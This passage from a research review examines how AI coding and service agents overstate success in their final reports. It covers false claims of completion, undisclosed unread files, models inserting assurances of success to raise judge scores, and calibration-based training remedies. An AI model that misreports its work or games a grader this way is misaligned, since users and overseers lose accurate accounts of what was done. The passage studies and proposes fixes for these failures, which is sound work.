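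Everyday reports are also unreliable, though less often than those in OverclaimBench. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and 162 of them (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. In OverclaimBench, 55% of all runs, complete or incomplete, produced misleading reports. The two studies define the problem differently, however. Yang and colleagues counted any claim that the record contradicted or didn't support, including wrong numbers and faulty technical explanations.

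Yang and colleagues analyzed a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository, so they were still missing from the contribution the user wanted. In 13.3% of the claims, agents misreported what they had observed. For example, one agent announced that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14 when it had grown to 10.

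Overstated success probably makes up a smaller share of all misreporting than the 69.3% in this set, which contains only claims that somebody noticed and challenged. Users can discover a false claim of success by trying the result, while a wrong explanation may never cause visible trouble.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, found fewer false reports in a different kind of task, in which coding agents built or improved other agents. The record contradicted 6 of the 42 final reports on building an agent and 3 of the 19 on improving one, or about 15% overall. All nine contradicted reports claimed completion, and none of the reports that admitted partial failure was contradicted. The researchers were looking for unsupported claims of completion, which largely explains why all the errors they found ran in that direction. The lack of contradictions among reports that admitted partial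 failure is more informative, although its weight depends on how many such reports there were.

### Whether a confident closing earns a better judgment

The human evidence on the third premise comes from ratings of whole answers, where raters tend to choose unhedged texts over hedged ones by a small margin. We can infer little from this about how raters judge a closing such as "I reviewed 30 of the 42 files", which states a specific limit with complete confidence. Raters may well prefer a report that claims all 42, but they would do so because it claims more work, not because it sounds more confident.

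In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of customer service agents from eight model families on tau2-bench, a set of simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. A program checks whether the agent made the right changes in each task. In 36% of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent's final message claimed that the action had gone through, for example that the customer's refund was on its way. These false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

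Five AI judges tried to tell false successes from true ones under several prompts. Their AUC never exceeded 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, even for judges with the full task specification. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with success language in the closing message 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs whose closing message admitted failure.

That gap is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. When Advani compared only failed runs, judges considered runs where the agent admitted failure more likely to have failed than runs where it claimed success about 70% to 82% of the time. But an agent's admission of failure is good evidence that it failed, so a sensible judge would also be surer that those runs had failed. The result matters for training whether or not it is a bias, because an agent that learned from these judges would lose reward by admitting a failure they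 would otherwise have missed.

Two further tests come closer to isolating the closing message. Advani removed it and asked the same judges again.

| AI judge | AUC with the closing message | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 |

Four of the five judges improved when confident closings were removed, but the average gain across all five was only 0.03. If those closings were the main reason for the judges' errors, removing them should have helped much more. The judges also did poorly on AppWorld, a set of tasks in email, shopping and other personal apps, where the agents wrote no closing message. There the judges seemed to take a long series of actions as a sign of success.

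In the other test, Advani took runs that had failed and admitted it, rewrote their closing messages to sound like confident completions, and left the rest of each run unchanged. The judges changed their verdict in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. This preliminary result is the best evidence that a closing message can change a judgment of the same work. But the rewriting replaced an admission of failure with a claim of success, so it changed what the message said as well as how confident it sounded.

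The words in these messages can help a trained system detect false successes. A simple classifier based on word frequencies ranked 72% of the false successes in the most suspicious tenth of runs, while the best AI judge ranked 13% there. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms.

### Conclusions that go beyond the source

A summary can also overstate a conclusion by leaving out its limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarized. They looked for three changes that broaden a finding: stating a result about certain participants as a general claim ("parental warmth is protective"), changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

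Claude's summaries didn't contain broad conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts, while DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries by experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts', which didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions.

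Asking ChatGPT-4o for accuracy made its summaries of medical abstracts more likely to contain broad conclusions. Of 100 abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the summaries written after a simple request and 80 of those written after a request to avoid inaccuracies. The models may have treated a request for accuracy as a request to state the main result firmly, though the cause can't be determined from the study.

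Dropping "in this sample" is much like dropping a hedge, because it leaves a plain statement, which readers take as confident. But Peters and Chin-Yee measured how faithful summaries were to their sources and didn't assess whether the broader conclusions were false. A change of tense, for example, might not mislead anyone.

Some of their results also count against raters' taste as the main cause. If training had taught the models to prefer broad claims, such claims should be most common in their most probable wording. Yet at a temperature of 0, where a model almost always picks the most probable next token, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Only 400 of the summaries used the lower setting, so this evidence is only tentative.

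### Automated graders and agents that lose track

None of these studies varied the ratings the models were trained on, so they document the behavior without identifying its cause. Smyth and colleagues suggest that raters may score a report lower when it admits a gap, citing Hosking and colleagues' experiments on assertiveness. They say that testing this explanation was beyond the scope of their work.

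Automated graders could produce the same behavior without human raters. Smyth and colleagues point out that when OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI attributed them to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came later and still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody tested the same models without this remedy, so its effect is unknown.

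Yang and colleagues mention two cases in which models learned to write what an automated judge rewards. One model, trained to predict what a computer environment would return, began to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores but not its accuracy. An assistant trained in a separate project added remarks that its answers were helpful or perfect. The argument about human raters still applies when an AI judge replaces them, but human preferences then matter only to the extent that the judge learned them.

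Training could also encourage confident closings even if the grader never reads the report. In many training setups for agents, a program checks the final result and gives one reward for the whole attempt. Successful attempts will usually end with a confident report, so training reinforces confident reports along with the work. If the training tasks are easy enough that the agent nearly always finishes them, reporting success is nearly always honest. The agent may then keep reporting success on harder tasks that it doesn't finish. Smyth and colleagues call this explanation goal misgeneralization, and it doesn't require a biased rater or judge.

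Agents may also simply misjudge their work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks. A second agent running the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability it was correct. The average predicted success rate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% for Gemini 3 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, while their actual success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%. The reviewers could barely tell good solutions from bad ones, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58.

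The look of finished work may contribute to agents' overconfidence. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17% three quarters of the way through a run and 61% for the completed solution, though the prompts differed, so the comparison is loose. When the researchers told reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the share of failed solutions given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. This suggests that agents are overconfident partly because they don't look for their mistakes. An agent that believes its repair works will sincerely report success, whatever raters prefer. But training that rewards confidence could have produced that belief, so this explanation doesn't fully rule out the others.

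Advani's telecom results suggest the same thing. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was gone. All three sets of tasks used the same models, so a fixed habit of claiming success can't explain the whole difference. The agents may have admitted failure in telecom because the customer told them the problem remained. But only 15 telecom runs were false successes, and the tasks differed in other ways.

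Misjudgment explains the OverclaimBench results less well. An agent may be wrong about whether a repair works, but the list of files it opened is in its context. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If agents were merely losing track, false claims should be most common among those that had missed only a file or two.

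Smyth and colleagues also ran 1,200 reviews in which they either required or prohibited subagents, helper agents that do part of the work and report back. Requiring them led to more complete reviews, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete didn't disclose the gap. A main agent that relies on its subagents' reports may not know what they skipped, so losing track could explain more of the undisclosed gaps in these reviews.

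### An experiment that could identify the cause

To test the argument about raters, researchers would have to vary the closing while keeping the work the same. They could start with several hundred finished agent runs, only some of which completed the task, and write three closings for each.

| Version | Closing summary |
|---|---|
| Plain | The security review is complete and found two problems. |
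| Strengthened | The security review is definitely complete and certainly found two problems. |
| Hedged | I think the security review is complete, and it seems to have found two problems. |

All three closings make the same claims, unlike Advani's rewritten messages. Each rater would compare two different runs, because anyone who saw the same work twice would guess the purpose of the test. The researchers would assign the closings at random. Half of the raters would see only the reports. The other half would also see the record, including which files the agent had opened, and the researchers would note whether these raters looked at it.

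If the argument is right, raters without the record should favor plain closings over hedged ones whether or not the review was complete. Raters with the record should favor the plain closing for complete reviews and the hedged one for incomplete reviews. If they favor the plain closing in both cases, giving raters the record won't be enough. If certainty doesn't affect either group's ratings, the third premise doesn't hold for closing summaries.

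The experiment would need about 970 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference for the plain closing if raters chose it 54.5% of the time, roughly the rate at which raters chose plain texts in the older datasets. Showing that access to the record removes this preference would take about 1,930 comparisons in each group.

Two additions would test the remaining premises. The first would move the same hedged sentence from the end of a report to its beginning, to show whether raters give more weight to the ending. The second would add reports that list the unread files, omit any mention of them, or falsely claim that the agent read them all. Comparing the ratings of these reports with the main results would help distinguish a dislike of uncertain wording from a preference for finished work.

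The last step would be to train copies of one model on the different sets of ratings and run each copy on tasks like those in OverclaimBench. If the copy trained on ratings from raters who didn't have the record overclaimed more than the copy trained on ratings from those who did, raters' inability to check the reports would be one cause of overclaiming. Another copy, trained on an AI judge's ratings of the same reports, would show whether automated graders have a similar or larger effect. If all the copies overclaimed as often as the model they started from, the habit probably came from earlier training or from agents misjudging their own work.

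## Methods that reduce the reward for unjustified confidence

A remedy should reward confidence when an answer is likely to be right and penalize it when it isn't. A fixed bonus for hedging doesn't do this, because it rewards doubt about a well-known fact as much as doubt about a guess. In the earlier illustration, a hedge reduced the reward by 0.18, and an asserted error reduced it by 1 if the rater caught it. The table shows the effect of adding a bonus for every hedge.

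| Bonus for hedging | Asserting pays above this chance of being right, if raters catch 9% of errors | The same, if raters catch 57% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always pays | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 0.18 | Never pays | Never pays |

A bonus of 0.16 gives a sensible threshold when raters catch few errors, but makes the model hedge far too often when they catch many. At 0.18, the model gets the most reward by hedging every answer, even to easy questions such as the capital of France.

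Removing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training a small Llama model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty, so the penalty must have caused them. The paper surveys 30 published bias corrections and finds none with enough reported evidence to rule out this effect. It recommends optimizing against the corrected reward and then measuring length, confidence and flattery together, since testing the reward model alone can miss the problem.

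### Changing what raters judge

The simplest change is to collect one score for correctness and another for style. A developer can then decide how much each should count, and a pleasant tone can't make up for an error that the rater noticed. Raters have to make a second judgment for each answer, though. Separate scores also don't help when raters miss errors, as Wu and Aji's crowd raters often did even when asked only about accuracy.

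Checking claims one by one makes raters look at statements they would otherwise skim, and a list of possible errors may also prime them to give errors more weight. The best evidence for claim-by-claim checking comes from the automated detector that compared each claim in an agent's report with the record. For human raters, the time required grows with the length of the answer. At two minutes per claim, an answer with 20 claims would take 40 minutes, far longer than Hosking and colleagues' raters typically spent.

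Experts find more errors, but they are slow and not always reliable, as the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study showed. Paying raters for accuracy has worked less well. Wen and colleagues' evaluators earned more for correct judgments but still accepted most of the wrong answers the model gave in the reading task after RLHF. This method also requires some questions with known answers.

Telling raters how to weigh accuracy against fluency takes almost no effort, but it can only help with errors they notice. The people who ignored hedges in the EMBER test had an answer key, so their results don't show that instructions would be enough without one.

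Developers can also screen raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect stable preferences and propose checking whether raters answer equivalent questions consistently. In two datasets they analyzed, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The analysis didn't cover accuracy, and a general consistency check wouldn't catch the bias against hedges, because a rater who always favors the surer answer is consistent. A targeted check could catch it by showing raters the same claim once plainly and once with a hedge, some time apart, and asking whether it is true. If their verdict changes with the wording, they are judging by tone. This check would use part of the rating budget on repeated items.

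### Rating an answer after its consequences are known

A rater who learns how things turned out no longer has to guess whether a confident answer was right. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call their version of this idea reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They tested it with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot can see the features of three products, and the shopper, who can't, needs a particular one, such as a television with 8K resolution. Training data are collected in four steps:

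1. A simulated shopper asks the chatbot about the products.
2. The shopper buys one of them or none.
3. A simulation reveals whether the purchase meets the shopper's requirement.
4. The shopper compares two such interactions and picks the better one.

Ordinary training lacks the third step, so a chatbot can earn a better rating by raising the shopper's hopes. With hindsight, false hopes don't help, because what the chatbot said doesn't change the product's features.

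Liang and colleagues trained one Llama 3 8B chatbot on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, then tested both with 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

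| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for preference annotation. People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so training on those immediate ratings would have barely favored the honest one. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two products had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did.

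The training ratings came from another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, so the study doesn't show how well hindsight ratings from people would work. The method also needs a trustworthy source of outcomes. Such a source is easy to provide for a product with listed features or a program that can be run, but for a factual question the outcome is whether the answer is true, and someone still has to find that out.

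### Correcting the reward model

Leng and colleagues developed two methods that don't change the raters' work. Both use a confidence score from 0 to 10 that the assistant states after its answer.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. The researchers take preference pairs in which one answer is clearly better and make two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. They then train the reward model to favor the high score on the chosen answer and the low score on the rejected one, by minimizing

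−ln σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − ln σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The corrected reward model then replaces the original in ordinary RLHF.

PPO-C keeps the original reward model and adjusts its output. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what remains, and compares this score with a running average of recent scores. If r₀ is the score without the confidence statement, m the running average and s the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

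r = r₀ + 2 × (r₀ − m) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 if the assistant states 90% confidence and 1.8 if it states 20%. An answer that scores −1 gets −2.6 with 90% confidence and 0.2 with 20%. Higher stated confidence therefore raises the reward of above-average answers and lowers that of below-average ones.

The table compares both methods with ordinary PPO for Llama 3 8B answering without written reasoning. The ordinary PPO training included no requests for a confidence score.

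| Question set | Calibration error: ordinary, PPO-M, PPO-C | Accuracy: ordinary, PPO-M, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.884, 0.839, 0.803 | 11.0%, 11.9%, 10.5% |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.068, 0.027, 0.032 | 91.1%, 89.8%, 90.6% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 0.173, 0.121, 0.046 | 76.4%, 77.1%, 77.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.425, 0.399, 0.349 | 46.5%, 47.0%, 44.6% |
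| Counting objects | 0.508, 0.479, 0.441 | 49.1%, 50.5%, 50.9% |
| Professional knowledge | 0.408, 0.385, 0.332 | 50.5%, 50.2%, 48.0% |

PPO-M and PPO-C both reduced calibration error on all six sets and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. General answer quality hardly changed. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, ordinary PPO got 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. On the harder technical questions of Arena-Hard, they got 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7 respectively.

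The improvement is less impressive on AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. PPO-M had a higher AUC than ordinary PPO on only three of the six sets and PPO-C on four, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any set. The assistants probably became better calibrated largely by stating lower confidence overall, which makes a reader more cautious but doesn't show which answers to doubt.

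Under PPO-C, the reward changes linearly with s, so an assistant whose expected score is even slightly above average does best to state full confidence rather than an intermediate level such as 70%. PPO-M similarly distinguishes only high scores from low ones. Neither method needs an answer key, but both use "better than the alternative" or "above average" as a substitute for "right".

Fein and colleagues instead remove the reward model's sensitivity to hedged wording. Before it computes a reward, the model represents the whole text as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. The method finds the direction in that space that corresponds to hedging:

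1. Give the reward model several hundred question-and-answer texts, each in a plain and a hedged version.
2. Average the points for the hedged texts and, separately, those for the plain texts.
3. Subtract the plain average from the hedged one and scale the result to length one. This is the hedging direction, p.
4. For every new text with point h, subtract the part of h that lies along p, and compute the reward from what is left: h − (p · h)p.

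In two dimensions, if p were (1, 0), the point (5, 2) would become (0, 2), and the first number could no longer influence the reward. The correction requires no retraining.

The table gives averages over the four question sets described earlier, before and after the correction. The third column of percentages covers only questions where the reward model had ranked the plain right answer first. RewardBench 2 is a general test of how well reward models choose the better answer.

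| Reward model | Hedged right beats plain wrong | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong | Plain right beats hedged right | RewardBench 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 46% → 72% | 5% → 60% | 98% → 65% | 89.4% → 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 53% → 74% | 13% → 64% | 97% → 68% | 85.4% → 86.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 28% → 60% | 5% → 60% | 99% → 63% | 69.8% → 69.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 75% | 26% → 70% | 95% → 72% | 79.8% → 79.6% |
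| DeBERTa | 40% → 49% | 34% → 46% | 70% → 59% | 26.4% → 24.2% |

Besides increasing the models' preference for hedged answers, the correction made Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for plain wording depend on whether it ranked the right answer first. This is close to rewarding confidence only when it is justified. Before the correction, when the model failed to rank the right answer first, it still preferred the plain version of that answer over the hedged one 94% of the time. After the correction, it did so 39% of the time, compared with 65% when it had ranked the right answer first.

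After the correction, the four newer models rated a hedged right answer above the plain one in 28% to 37% of the cases where they had recognized the right answer (third column). An assistant trained on these rewards might therefore learn to hedge needlessly. For confidence labels, a similar correction raised the correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Applying the correction at half strength avoided this drop. Developers would have to tune the correction for each model, because a direction that carries a bias in one model can carry useful information in another.

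Fein and colleagues didn't train an assistant with the corrected rewards for hedging. Until somebody does, the swap described in *Reward Bias Substitution* remains possible.

### Scoring stated confidence against the truth

With an answer key, a developer can reward calibration directly. Let q be the confidence a model states, and let c be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. The Brier score, written as a reward, is −(q − c)². If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

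−[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is negative unless q = p, when it is zero. A model therefore gets the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right.

Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being correct, and the penalty is the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Stating 70% gives an expected reward of −0.21, stating 90% or 50% gives −0.25, and stating 100% gives −0.30. The difference must be squared because, with an unsquared penalty, the average penalty would be 0.30 for stating 100% and 0.42 for stating 70%, so the model would do best by exaggerating its confidence.

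However, a model can get a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding a point for a correct answer. The reward becomes c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability. An answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with 40% confidence, now earns 0.16 on average, while a deliberate error given with 0% confidence earns nothing.

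Some scoring rules that favor honest confidence cannot be combined with correctness in this way. The logarithmic rule, for example, rewards the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Combined with a point for correctness, it gives an honest 50% answer an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero. The model would get a higher expected reward by being wrong on purpose whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%.

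Damani and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). They trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. They compared RLCR with training that rewarded only correctness.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Six other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
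|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Unlike the corrections by Leng and colleagues, RLCR clearly improved both calibration and the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by less than a point. On unfamiliar questions, the model was still miscalibrated by 21 points on average, though this was less than half the error with the ordinary reward. It sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

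Results were similar in mathematics, where calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy barely changed, from 72.9% to 72.7%. A variant first trained on examples of reasoning about uncertainty was better calibrated on other subjects, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained on correctness alone.

The method makes answers longer because the model reasons about its uncertainty before stating a number. On HotpotQA, the average rose from 92 tokens to 249. When the researchers told the trained model to skip this reasoning, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error was 0.09, still far below 0.37. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning.

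RLCR uses no human raters, so it avoids their biases but works only where a program can check the answer. It scores a confidence number that the model states separately from its answer, and the answer may still sound sure even when the number is low. Developers must therefore show readers the number or train the model to match its wording to it.

### Long answers with many claims

A long answer can contain both well-known facts and guesses. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) criticizes RLCR for giving the whole answer a single confidence score, so readers can't tell which claims to doubt. A biography might deserve high confidence in the person's profession but only 30% in their date of birth.

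Liu and Wang also argue that adding a Brier score for each claim to the reward doesn't solve the problem. The kind of reinforcement learning used in RLCR compares several complete answers to the same question. Because those answers make different claims, the differences in reward mostly reflect how many claims are right, which obscures the effect of well-placed confidence. As the model improves and most of its claims become right, it can also score well easily by stating high confidence everywhere. When Liu and Wang trained a model this way, about 95% of its confidence scores exceeded 0.9.

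Their own method, CURE, separates the two goals:

1. The model learns to list its claims with a confidence score for each. An automatic checker compares the claims with evidence from web searches, and another model corrects the scores in the training examples.
2. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers that make the same claims with different confidence. The preferred version has lower confidence in wrong claims and higher confidence in right ones.
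3. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct claims. It changes only the wording of the claims, which protects the confidence scores learned in the second stage.

The second stage resembles the controlled comparisons that researchers use to detect rater bias. Both responses in a pair make the same claims, so the model can learn only from the difference in confidence. In the third stage, each claim subtracts 0.6 from the reward and a correct one adds 1, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be right.

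The method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's claims from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, a set of questions that require long factual answers, and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. The next table compares the method with joint training on a third set, FactBench.

| Training | Accuracy of claims | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and relevance only | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.605 |
| Accuracy and confidence together | 83.9% | 0.154 | 0.620 |
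| CURE | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.667 |

CURE's main advantage over joint training is in AUC. Joint training did almost as well on the other two measures because high confidence in everything is fairly well calibrated when 84% of claims are right. On biographies, CURE had a worse calibration error than the untrained model (0.189 against 0.124) and a slightly lower AUC. The automatic checker that labeled the training claims also graded the final ones, which may have favored CURE.

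These results suggest that RLCR's success may not carry over to reports and summaries. They don't contradict the results of Damani and colleagues, who trained on short answers that each make one main claim.

CURE can also omit claims whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold and show the confidence scores of the rest. This makes the answer more accurate but can hide what is missing. If a biography omits a date of birth, for example, the reader may not realize that the model had a date with low confidence. In an agent's closing summary, such an omission would resemble the failure to mention unread files in OverclaimBench. The agent should therefore also report what it leaves out.

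### Hedges that inform and hedges that protect the speaker

One objection to all these methods is that people need answers they can use. If an assistant expresses doubt about everything, its users have to do the work themselves, and they may learn to ignore its warnings.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured this drawback using recorded puzzle games in which a person described a piece and an AI worker, GPT-4.1, had to pick it out of 24 similar ones. The worker chose correctly in only 36% of the turns used in the study. The researchers showed 210 people the conversation up to one of the worker's replies and asked whether they would accept the move. Each person saw one of five versions.

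| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges placed only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Well-placed hedges helped them about as much as seeing the board did. When wrong moves carried such a hedge, people accepted 34% of them, compared with 59% of the same moves with the description alone. But the researchers used an answer key to decide where to hedge, which a real assistant doesn't have.

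On these turns, the model's own uncertainty distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than chance, and 13 of the 42 moves it marked as doubtful were right. People's acceptance of those 13 moves fell from 87% to 49%. The researchers report this drop without a significance test, so its exact size is uncertain. People also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that had no hedge (62% against 56%), perhaps because they took the missing hedge as a sign of confidence.

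If accepting a right move and refusing a wrong one count equally, participants made good decisions about 42% of the time with the original message, 56% with the description, 67% with well-placed hedges and 54% with the model's own hedges. The model's hedges therefore didn't improve decisions beyond what the description achieved, and may have made them slightly worse. This supports the objection, but only for hedges that don't correspond to errors. The remedy is to improve the model's knowledge of its own uncertainty before making it express more uncertainty.

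Like a confident tone, a hedge informs a reader only if it correlates with accuracy, so it must appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Someone who adds "I may be wrong, so please check" to every answer doesn't help the reader tell which ones are wrong, but can point to the warning after any mistake. A flat bonus for hedging would encourage this habit. The Brier score would not, because a model that always states the same moderate confidence loses reward on the answers it knows.

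The puzzle experiment suggests that precise descriptions are another way to keep answers usable. The descriptions expressed no doubt, yet they reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without affecting acceptance of right ones, because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. A specific limit in a closing summary, such as "I reviewed 30 of the 42 files", works similarly. The user learns what remains to be done, and a rater with the record can check whether the statement is true. Neither can check "I'm not entirely sure the review is complete", so that sentence is much safer for a model that hasn't kept track of its work.
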